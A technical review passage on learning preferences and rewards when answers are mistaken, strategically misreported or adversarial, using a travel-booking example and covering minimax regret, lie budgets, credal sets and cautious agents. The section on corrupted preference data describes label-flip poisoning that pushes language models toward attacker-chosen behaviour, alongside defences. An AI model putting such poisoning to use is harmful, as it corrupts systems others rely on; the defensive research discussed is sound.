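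Abernethy and colleagues ran an online test in which 500 people each answered 16 questions about digital cameras. They assigned 125 people to each of four ways of choosing questions and analysed all the answers with the pooled Bayesian model. Their error-tolerant questions gave the best predictions on 8 of 12 measures and were never significantly worse than the alternatives, which included cutting that assumes error-free answers. Because the same model analysed every group's answers, the test shows only that mistakes can lead a learner that assumes error-free answers to ask less useful questions. It does not measure the additional harm from interpreting the answers as error-free.

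### Regret guarantees after a mistake

A mistake can also make a regret-based recommender stop asking too early, with a false guarantee.

Suppose the user with w = 0.1 again says "A" to "A or B?" by mistake. The assistant then asks "A or C?", and the user truthfully answers "C". The error-free set now runs from 0.5 to about 0.56, and C is the best of the three trips for every w in that range. Minimax regret is therefore zero, so the assistant stops and recommends C, even though the user would gain 3.9 from switching to B.

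Bourdache and colleagues measured this problem on a much larger task. The system had to recommend a selection from 100 items under a weight limit. Each item contributed to five objectives, and each simulated user cared about only one of them, which the system did not know. At each step, the system asked the user to compare its current recommendation with the strongest challenger. Random noise in the users' judgements made about 24% of their answers wrong.

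They compared a Bayesian version of this procedure with a set-based version that assumes error-free answers, cuts the set and minimises the maximum regret. A recommendation's score is its value to the user divided by the value of the best possible selection. Over 50 instances of the task, the set-based version settled on a recommendation after fewer questions, but it never scored above 0.94 and scored 0.9 or less in three quarters of the instances. The Bayesian version scored at least 0.95 in three quarters of the instances from the sixth question onwards. When about 16% of answers were wrong, its average final score was at least 0.98.

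The Bayesian version had an advantage because Bourdache and colleagues generated the answers from the response model it assumed. A user who cares about a single objective is also a severe test for a method that cuts the set as if every answer were correct, because the true weights lie at a corner of the set, far from the compromises in the middle. With so many wrong answers, however, such a method would probably exclude the true weights at most positions in the set. Even at an error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one mistake in 10 questions is 65%.

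### Sets that allow for mistakes

All these studies change two things at once when they compare an error-free set with a probabilistic method, because they replace the set with a distribution and also allow for mistakes in the answers. Toubia and colleagues proved that a uniform prior with an error-free likelihood is equivalent to the set, so it would exclude the truth just as permanently. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against assuming error-free answers, but weak evidence against using sets.

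A set-based learner need not be so fragile. The assistant could repeat each question until the person has chosen one option twice, and only then cut the set. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, the chance of a wrong cut falls from 10% to 2.8%. Over ten cuts, the chance of excluding the truth falls from 65% to about 25%, but the assistant has to ask about 22 questions instead of 10.

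Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, noted that the minimax-regret methods they reviewed could not handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) kept minimax regret but allowed for inconsistent answers, and its results worsened only slightly when the actual amount of noise differed from the assumed amount. Minimax regret can also continue after contradictory answers when it is extended with belief functions, as in *Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty*, or with possibility theory. Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, show in simulations that the possibility-theory version can detect both users' mistakes and a wrong model of their preferences.

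None of the experiments described here tests more general credal sets, such as one representing an unknown error rate. The travel example suggests that such a set might recover from a mistaken answer as quickly as the single posterior did. Suppose the assistant has a uniform prior on w and knows only that the error rate is the same for every question and lies between 5% and 30%. After one mistaken "A" and two true "B"s, the probability that w is below 0.5 lies between 0.70 and 0.95. The lower expectation of B is 6 and that of C is about 5.3, so Gamma-maximin already books B.

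Recovery takes longer if the error rate can vary between questions within the same limits. In the worst case, the user was most reliable when they said "A" and least reliable each time they said "B". After n true answers, the odds that w is below 0.5 could then be as low as (7/3)ⁿ to 19. Gamma-maximin still books C after three true answers and switches to B after the fourth.

If the error rate is constant but could be as high as 50%, the assistant never recovers. At that rate the answers contain no information, so one member of the credal set keeps its mean of 0.5 for w however many times the user says "B". The lower expectation of B stays at 5, below that of C. An assistant with a credal set can therefore handle mistakes without knowing the exact error rate, but it needs an upper limit below 50%. A company could estimate this limit by asking some customers the same question twice. If mistakes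 are independent, the two answers will differ 18% of the time at an error rate of 10%, and 42% of the time at a rate of 30%.

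## Answers chosen by an adversary

The false answers considered so far were accidents, but a false answer can do more harm when someone chooses it for its effect. Researchers use the word "adversary" in three ways. In proofs, it often means an imaginary user who answers honestly but as unhelpfully as possible, so that a guarantee holds whatever the real user says. It can also mean a real person who misreports their preferences to steer a decision that also affects other people, or an attacker who corrupts part of the data so that the system serves someone else.

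### Coordinated lies

Suppose the user's true w is 0.1, but a travel agent with access to the account answers "A" all five times the assistant asks "A or B?" If the assistant assumes each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, each "A" multiplies the odds that w is above 0.5 by 9. After five answers the odds are 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of the wrong half, and the assistant books A, which is worth 1 to this user. If the user then regains control of the account, five true answers only bring the odds back to even, and the assistant books B after the sixth.

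The mistake is assuming that errors are independent. Five accidental errors in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, but someone who has decided to lie can give five false answers as easily as one.

A credal set of priors hardly helps, because the assistant updates every prior in the set with the same false response model. If it applies epsilon-contamination of 10% to its uniform prior, the lowest odds in the set after the five answers are still about 48,000 to 1.

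### A budget of lies

A learner can instead limit how many answers are false without assuming which ones. With a lie budget of k, it keeps the set

R_k = {r : at most k answers contradict r}

When k = 0, this is the ordinary feasible set. If the record contains at most k lies, the true reward function stays in the set, no matter how the adversary chose those lies.

Asking the same question 2k + 1 times is enough to determine which half of the range is right. At most k of the answers are false, which is too few to rule out the right half, and the remaining k + 1 or more rule out the wrong one. The learner can stop early once it has received the same answer k + 1 times. The earlier rule of repeating a question until the person has chosen one option twice is the case k = 1.

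If more than k answers are lies, the set can exclude the true w without any sign of an error. Suppose k = 2, and the travel agent gives three of five answers while the user gives the other two. The three lies rule out every w below 0.5, including the true one, and the two true answers are too few to rule out the upper half. The assistant would get the same set from a comfort-loving user who answered wrongly twice. One more true answer would leave only the point w = 0.5, but the assistant has no reason to ask again.

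A larger budget prevents this but slows learning. With k = 5, the travel agent's five lies rule out nothing, and both maximin and minimax regret select C. The assistant would also book C for an honest user with w = 0.9 who had said "A" five times, and this user would lose 3.1 compared with A.

This protection comes from the response model and doesn't require a set-based representation. A Bayesian can give the same likelihood to every record with at most k lies and zero to all others. The support of the posterior is then R_k. With k = 5 and a uniform prior, the mean of w is still 0.5 after the five lies, so an assistant that maximises expected reward also books C.

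Mathematicians have studied lie budgets through the Rényi-Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which the answerer may lie. Alfréd Rényi described it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later rediscovered it. Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find one object among a million if one answer may be false. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. Repeating each question until two answers agree would take up to 41, but the best strategy needs 25.

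A counting argument shows why at least 25 questions are needed. With q questions, each object could produce q + 1 different records, one without a lie and one for a lie at each position. No two objects may share a record, and there are only 2^q records, so a million times (q + 1) cannot exceed 2^q. The smallest such q is 25. An assistant may need more questions than this, because the best strategy can use questions about any group of objects, whereas comparing two trips only splits the range of w at one point.

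Bertsimas and O'Hair introduced a lie budget to preference elicitation in 2013. As Sauré and Vielma describe it, their version of the polyhedral method allows for a fraction of the answers being reversed. The computation is harder than ordinary cutting because the set becomes a union of polyhedra, one for each choice of answers to disregard. With 16 answers and up to k = 2 disregarded, there are 137 such choices.

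### Planning for the least helpful answers

Phebe Vayanos and colleagues, in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the total size of the errors instead of their number. If the user picks x over y in question i, the method requires only that

u · (x − y) ≥ −ε_i, where every ε_i ≥ 0 and ε_1 + … + ε_n ≤ Γ

The two kinds of budget can keep opposite parts of the range. Suppose a user says they prefer A to an imaginary trip worth 7.5 to everyone, which implies that w is at least 0.75. They then say they prefer B to the same trip, which implies that w is at most 0.25. A budget of one lie keeps both ends and rules out the middle, because a user there would have had to lie twice. A size budget of Γ = 5 keeps exactly the range from 0.25 to 0.75, because a user outside that range would have had to make one error larger than 5.

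A size budget therefore suits users who err when options are close. Vayanos and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and suggest setting Γ from the expected amount of random noise. A size budget gives little protection against deliberate lies. For a user with w = 0.1, each false "A" to "A or B?" is an error of size 8, so Γ would have to be 40 to keep the true w after five such answers. The program Vayanos and colleagues use also never asks the same question twice.

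The adversary in this work is imaginary. For each possible list of questions, the program finds the answers that would leave the best recommendation with the lowest guaranteed value. It then asks the questions on the list for which that value is highest. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so the program starts with a few and adds the pattern on which its current list does worst, much as Regan and Boutilier's method built up a list of challenges.

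Whether a question is worth asking against such an adversary depends on the decision rule. Suppose only A and B are available. The question "A or B?" is valuable under maximin because it raises the guarantee from 0 to 5. If the assistant may also choose by tossing a coin, it can guarantee 5 without asking. The question can't improve on this, because every choice is worth 5 to a user with w = 0.5. Vayanos and colleagues prove that no question raises the maximin guarantee if the options include all mixtures. This result does not extend to minimax regret. In the example, the coin toss has a maximum regret of 5, and the answer reduces it to 0.

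They compared their maximin method with others on randomly generated problems, each with 50 simulated users. The table shows averages across problems after 10 questions. Guaranteed utility is scaled so that 0 is the guarantee without any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the user. A rank of 1 means the user received their favourite option.

| How the method chooses questions | Guaranteed utility, worst user | True rank, worst user | True rank, average user |
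|---|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.91 | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Gaussian (Sauré and Vielma) | 0.50 | 19.4 | 4.0 |
| Random | 0.54 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.40 | 29.9 | 7.8 |
| Fixed-error mixture | 0.28 | 27.3 | 5.7 |
| Error-free set | 0.25 | 28.4 | 6.7 |

The method's large advantage in guaranteed utility is partly by design, since it maximises that quantity. The Bayesian Gaussian method did slightly better for the average user, so planning for the worst case mainly helped the users whom the other methods served worst.

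Vayanos and colleagues also applied the minimax-regret version to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. Using records of 22,165 people, they generated 25 allocation policies and described each by 17 attributes, such as fairness between groups. They tested the method only on simulated policy-makers. After seven questions, it always recommended the policy-maker's favourite policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they were not.

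### People who misreport to get their way

When a system learns from several people, each may gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to trips. Two friends travel together, one who cares only about comfort and the other only about food. The first trip scores 1/2 on both, and the second scores 3/4 on comfort and 0 on food. If both answer honestly, a system that maximises their average reward books the first trip. If the comfort-lover answers as if they also hated food, the system books the second. The comfort-lover's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the friends' average reward falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

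A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from diverse people are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about.

They also prove that, with m people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/m of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the learning problem into an election. A classic theorem about voting then implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and both can be very bad for the group.

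Their own method avoids this limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. It combines a set of reward functions with maximin:

1. Estimate each person's feature weights, and draw a confidence set around the estimate.
2. Pick one member from each person's set and take the median weight for each feature. Collect the medians for all such picks.
3. Choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward over this collection.

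The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people have w = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the third person can raise the mean from 0.4 to 0.53 by answering as if w were 1, but the median stays at 0.4. Two people who lied together could still move it.

Suppose each person answers n questions and there are d features. Ignoring constants, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ κ √((d + log(m/δ)) / n)

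loss in average reward ≤ √(d log(m/δ) / m) + mκ* √((d + log(m/δ)) / n)

Here κ is large if a person's questions reveal little about some possible plan, and κ* is the same measure for the best plan only. Quadrupling the number of answers per person halves the possible gain from lying. Adding people reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second, so the loss vanishes only if n grows faster than m².

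The guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that answers follow the logistic model for some reward function, whether true or pretended. The most restrictive assumption is that the system can adjust every feature independently. This rules out forced trade-offs such as paying more for comfort, and the assistant's whole problem in the travel example is a trade-off of this kind.

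Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that are exactly strategyproof. One decides each question by a vote in which extra support never hurts an option. Another, random dictatorship, answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Exaggeration gains nothing under either rule because only the direction of a person's preference counts. The weakness is that neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. If 99 people slightly prefer an option that would greatly harm one other person, random dictatorship picks that option 99% of the time.

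Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total welfare when people's disagreements are lopsided. Such disagreements did not arise in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, so random dictatorship lost only a limited share of welfare there.

They also find that standard training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof vote if people's answers are error-free and the training questions match those the model meets later. This result applies to a model that answers at random in proportion to the votes, whereas a system that always picks the top-scoring option can reward lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this problem for methods that implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival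 that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank A first, C second and B last, and two rank C first, A second and B last. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer C falsely rank A last, C wins by 7 points to 6.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer-prediction schemes, which can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can observe the truth directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

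### Corrupted preference data

An attacker's answers need not reflect any real preferences. Several studies cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) show that false comparisons in training data can push a language model towards behaviour the attacker chose. Some of these attacks reverse existing answers rather than adding new ones.

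*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts most defences into two groups. Some assume an explicit model of the errors, such as a known rate of reversed answers, and this assumption may be unrealistic. Others optimise for the worst distribution within some distance of the observed data, which amounts to applying Gamma-maximin to a credal set.

A third option is to assume a limit on the share of corrupted data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an attacker has altered at most a fraction ε of the comparisons, by changing the answers or the descriptions of what people compared. The learner fits a reward model, builds a confidence set around it, and picks the plan with the best worst case over that set. The guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible plans.

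Yang and colleagues combine a lie budget with a single estimate. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the simplified models they analyse, reversing one answer shifts the training signal by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses are. The learner can therefore calculate each answer's potential effect without knowing which answers are false. It then removes the K answers with the largest effects, or gives them less weight.

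Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the potential effects of N answers. If at most K are false, the error in the training signal after removal is at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K s_(K+1)) / N + K s_(K+1) / (N − K)

The first term covers honest information the learner may have discarded, and the second covers the lies that remain. By the same reasoning, the error in ordinary training is at most (s₁ + … + s_K) / N, which is never larger than this two-term bound. The two-term bound therefore limits the error but does not show that removing answers reduces it. Yang and colleagues also bound how far the final model can drift, if training stays within a limited region. As with the set R_k, the guarantee fails if K is too low.

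The main experiments reversed 30% of 160,000 training comparisons, as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean data. The method removes the answers with the largest potential effects. When those were the false answers, which is the most favourable case for the method, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, removal lowered the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with training that used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. When fewer answers were false, the information lost through removal could outweigh the benefit.

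### Limiting the influence of an answer or a source

A Bayesian can limit the influence of a single answer through the choice of likelihood. Under the logistic model with β = 1, one "A" multiplies the odds of w = 0.9 against w = 0.1 by about 3,000. If the likelihood instead has people answering at random 10% of the time and following the logistic model otherwise, the same answer multiplies the odds by only about 19.

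*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives each answer its own correction:

P(x over y in answer i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y) + δ_i)))

Most of the corrections δ_i are zero. If an answer conflicts strongly with the rest, the learner can explain it with a large correction instead of changing its estimate of the rewards.

Limiting how much each answer can change the odds doesn't protect against coordinated lies, because the limited effects still multiply. The five lies at the start of this section produced odds of 59,049 to 1, although each could change the odds by a factor of only 9. The assistant also needs to allow for the possibility that several answers are false together.

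Suppose it gives a probability of 1% that someone else controls a session and says "A" every time. After five "A"s in one session, the odds that w is above 0.5 are

(0.99 × 0.9⁵ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01) ≈ 59 to 1

More "A"s in that session can't raise the odds above about 67 to 1, because a long unbroken run is also evidence of an intruder. If the user later says "B" three times in a separate session, the odds become about 12 to 1 in favour of the lower half and the assistant books B. When the assistant assumed that errors were independent, it needed six true answers instead of three.

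This correction requires knowing which answers came from the same source. *Users as Annotators* (2025) takes comparisons from ordinary, unvetted users and filters and weights the data by a quality signal.

Even with this model, the assistant gets the first booking wrong. At odds of 59 to 1 it still books A, and it would book C only if its prior probability that the session was compromised were at least about 51%. When an attacker supplies every answer, the assistant needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the user's confirmation by phone before it pays for the trip.

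## Situations the answers never covered

The assistant could learn w almost exactly by asking more questions about daytime trips, but it would learn nothing about v, the user's taste for night travel. Economists call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of the kind collected would only narrow it to a set, called the identified set. If the user follows the logistic model with a known β, unlimited answers to "A or B?" determine w, because each value of w produces a different share of "A" answers. The identified set then pairs that value of w with every v from −1 to 1. Partial identification can occur even when the hypothesis space contains the truth and every answer is honest.

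### Rewards that agree until the environment changes

Watching someone's behaviour over time leaves a similar gap. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour. If the person follows the logistic model, these functions can differ in two ways: by terms that cancel from one step to the next, as in the earlier discounting example, and in how they divide reward among the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same.

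Suppose a user often books a route with a connection that travellers make 90% of the time. Three reward functions give this route the same value:

| User | Reward if they make the connection | Reward if they miss it | Value at 90% | Value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind missing it | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hates missing it | 8 | −2 | 7 | 3 |
| Enjoys an unplanned stopover | 6 | 16 | 7 | 11 |

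No record of bookings with a 90% chance of making the connection can distinguish these users. If a strike lowers that chance to 50%, the assistant should book the route for some of them and avoid it for others.

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless if the response model is correct and nothing changes, because all the compatible reward functions then rank every plan in the same order. Any change in the effects of actions, however small, removes this guarantee. Some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are then as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's scale allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect. As with their results on misspecification, the scale ignores the size of the rewards. A limit on the size of rewards also limits the loss from a small change. For example, if the chance of making the connection falls only to 89%, the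 three values stay between 6.9 and 7.1.

Most reward-learning algorithms pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no estimate of how much loss the choice could cause. They first specify what the learned reward is for, then choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. This worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that purpose. When the purpose is planning, the rule is minimax regret. After the answer "A", the measure is 0.5 if the assistant has to choose among A, B and C, so the answer almost settles the booking. If D, the night journey, is also on sale, the measure rises to 10 and the booking remains open.

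### The part of a prior that data never revise

A Bayesian can always calculate a posterior for v, but its shape comes from the prior. Let φ be the quantity that the data can identify and θ the quantity of interest. Then

P(θ | data) = ∫ P(θ | φ) P(φ | data) dφ

The data change the probabilities of φ but not the conditional prior, P(θ | φ). In the travel example, φ is w and θ is v. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2009) illustrates this with a θ that lies between φ and φ plus a known constant. As data accumulate, the learner learns the two limits, but its belief about where θ lies between them does not change.

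The published version, Moon and Schorfheide (2012), compares Bayesian credible sets with frequentist confidence sets. A 90% credible set contains θ with posterior probability 90%. A 90% confidence set comes from a procedure that would capture the true θ in at least 90% of repeated samples, whatever the true value is. The two normally coincide in large samples, but not under partial identification, because the narrowest credible sets exclude part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond it.

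With a uniform prior on v, a central 90% credible interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9. With a prior density of 1 − |v|, which puts more weight on users who are nearly indifferent, it runs from −0.68 to 0.68. Both intervals exclude the users who most hate night travel, and more answers about daytime trips, however many, would not change either one. Neither interval is a mistake by Bayesian standards, because the assistant still gives the excluded values a probability of 10%. But a designer who sees the narrower interval may think the assistant has learned something about v. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and the conditional prior alongside any credible set.

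Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for φ, which the data can correct, but replace the single conditional prior with every conditional prior that puts all its probability inside the identified set. This produces a credal set. As data accumulate, its range of posterior means converges to the identified set, or to the smallest convex set containing it.

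For the travel assistant, this means keeping the uniform belief about w between 0.5 and 1 while letting the mean of v be anything from −1 to 1. A is then worth exactly 7.5 on average, while the average value of D can be anywhere from −1.5 to 18.5. The earlier rule of dropping low-likelihood distributions would not narrow this range, because the daytime answers were equally likely under every prior for v. The set stays wide here because there is no relevant evidence, unlike in the earlier cases of inertia, where a set stayed wide despite such evidence.

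Allowing every conditional prior can overstate the assistant's ignorance, since the set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the user hating night travel. As a compromise, *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proposes allowing only conditional priors within a chosen KL divergence of a benchmark. It suggests setting that limit from a plausible range of means for some quantity the researcher knows about. A travel company could base the benchmark on other customers who have tried night trains, and the range on how much the average preference varies between groups of customers.

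### Whether to book the night journey

Suppose the assistant's belief is uniform over w from 0.5 to 1 and v from −1 to 1. The table compares the four trips, with worst cases and regrets calculated over the whole rectangle of possible values.

| Option | Expected reward | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the comfortable trip | 7.5 | 5 | 12 (against D, at w = 0.5, v = 1) |
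| B, the cheap trip | 2.5 | 0 | 20 (against D, at w = 1, v = 1) |
| C, the compromise | 5.75 | 5.5 | 14 (against D, at w = 1, v = 1) |
| D, the night journey | 8.5 | −3 | 10 (against A, at w = 1, v = −1) |

Expected reward and minimax regret select D, while maximin selects C. Minimax regret is therefore not cautious about the unfamiliar trip, even though it uses a set. It compares the loss from denying a night journey to someone who would love it with the loss from booking one for someone who would hate it, and the first loss is slightly larger.

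Under epsilon-contamination of the uniform belief, the lower expectation of A is still 7.5 − 2.5ε. For D it is

8.5(1 − ε) − 3ε = 8.5 − 11.5ε

The two are equal at ε = 1/9. Under gamma-maximin, the assistant books D when ε is below 1/9, A when it is between 1/9 and 7/9, and, as before, C when it is above 7/9. The assistant therefore gives up the night journey (D) at a doubt of about 11%, but gives up the comfortable trip (A), about which it has some evidence, only at about 78%.

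With Giacomini and Kitagawa's credal set, Gamma-maximin also selects A. Maximin on the feasible set selects C because it discards the assistant's belief about w along with its belief about v. With the credal set, the assistant is cautious only about the taste it has never asked about.

All these choices depend on assumptions about v that no daytime answer can correct. The expected-reward choice switches from D to A if the mean of v is below −0.1. The minimax-regret choice switches to A if the assistant allows v to be as low as −1.3 instead of −1, because the largest regret of D then rises to 13. The representation can show that the assistant knows nothing about v, but whether the assistant then acts cautiously depends on the decision rule and on these assumptions.

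### Reward functions written for other situations

A designer who writes a reward function by hand also thinks of only some situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and the robot may drive through it.

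Their method treats the written reward function, called the proxy, as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer tends to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β measures the designer's skill. If that environment has no lava, every penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour there. The posterior over the lava penalty therefore stays as wide as the prior, as does the assistant's posterior over v.

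Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that maximises expected reward would ignore the spread of the posterior over reward functions. Their robot instead samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. They tested it on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and nothing that identified lava. In both versions, it entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the proxy reward literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the labels were not a linear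 function of the raw measurements.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since maximin compares reward levels across possible users. Suppose the travel assistant measures every reward relative to A. The worst cases are 0 for A, −4 for C and −10 for both B and D, so it books A. If it measures rewards relative to D instead, the worst cases are 0 for D and −12 or lower for the others, so it books D, the night journey. The assistant always chooses the reference option unless another is better for every possible user. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in the training environment, which makes familiar behaviour the default.

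Later versions differ in how the robot avoids risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a policy that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions. The policy also penalises an action that might be unusually good.

### Balancing the average against the bad tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning only for the worst case leads to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, chooses the plan with the highest value of

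λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

where the averages are over the posterior and the designer chooses both λ and the share of cases that count as worst. At λ = 1, this is ordinary expected reward. If the travel assistant counts the worst tenth of cases, the bad-tail averages are 5.25 for A, 5.53 for C and −0.69 for D. It books D if λ is above about 0.86, A if λ is between 0.14 and 0.86, and C if λ is lower.

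Brown and colleagues first applied BROIL to a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts, where leaving old parts in place loses little on average but occasionally loses a great deal. The plan with λ = 1 never replaced any parts, while the plan with λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Plans with λ between these values greatly reduced the worst losses and lowered expected reward only slightly.

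In a second test, a single demonstration crossed only white cells, so the cost of red cells was unclear. The plan optimized for the mean reward took a shortcut through red. The most cautious plan also took a shortcut, but through just one red cell, because white cells might be costly too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When λ was low, a version that compared every plan with the demonstrator's plan avoided red entirely. Making the same comparison in the travel example leads the assistant to book A for every λ up to about 0.89, and it never books C.

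*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and tested a close parallel to the night journey. A simulated robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered a certain region of the tabletop. In the posterior, the reward weight for that region ranged from −1 to 1. During testing, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The table shows averages for episodes of 200 steps.

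| What the arm's plan maximised | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward function | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward function | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Mix of average and bad tail | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The mean weight for the unknown region happened to be slightly positive, so planning with the mean gave no incentive to avoid it. The cautious planner stayed out and spent about as much time at the target as the planner that used the mean, though results varied widely between episodes. In another test, avoiding a region that was good on average but occasionally terrible did lower the expected reward. Training also became unstable when λ was close to zero. A plan trained with λ = 0 did worse than one trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the bad tail.

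### Agents that avoid the unprecedented

These methods need a hypothesis space that contains the danger, at least as a possible weight on something the robot can measure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, seek a guarantee for dangers that nobody has described. Their agent observes its rewards directly but doesn't know how the world produces them. It holds a posterior over a very large class of world models and acts as follows:

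1. Rank the models by posterior probability and keep the most probable until together they exceed a share β of the total.
2. Find the plan whose worst expected reward among these models is highest.
3. Hand the decision to a trusted mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Otherwise follow the plan.

The agent thus turns a probability distribution into a set and applies a worst-case rule. The safety proof uses partial identification. For any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion, the class contains a model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before E can separate the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, never changes. If β is high enough, the gloomy model stays in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter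 prove that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × p)

where p is the prior probability of the true model. If p is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%, but a β of 0.99 gives no guarantee at all. As in Moon and Schorfheide's result, a set that covers 99% of the posterior can leave out a possibility that the data never tested.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The guarantees require that the true model is in the class and that the mentor would not cause E. Nobody could run the agent except with very simple models, and the performance results don't show how long learning takes.

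Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that has a single prior and maximises expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as a large negative number, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a lot. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected reward falls too low, and also at random times, which become less frequent.

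The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that a mentor, not the agent's own planning, will be the first to trigger any unprecedented event with a simple enough description. This safety bound is tighter than the one from 2020, but the agent is still an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

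The travel assistant could use the same idea. If it assigns a 5% probability to the night journey being a disaster with a reward of −20, D's expected reward is 0.95 × 8.5 − 0.05 × 20, or about 7.1, so it books A. A single distribution can therefore produce caution under the ordinary expected-reward rule, provided the designer builds the risk of unfamiliar options into the prior.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares two ways of keeping an agent close to a trusted person's behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the person might never take, and a powerful optimiser can exploit this. A pessimistic imitator avoids any action that a plausible model of the person rules out, and asks for help when the models disagree.

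### What caution costs

Caution about unfamiliar options also rules out good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Under the uniform belief, booking A instead of D loses 1 point of reward on average, and booking C loses 2.75. For a user who loves night travel, booking A loses between 10 and 12 points.

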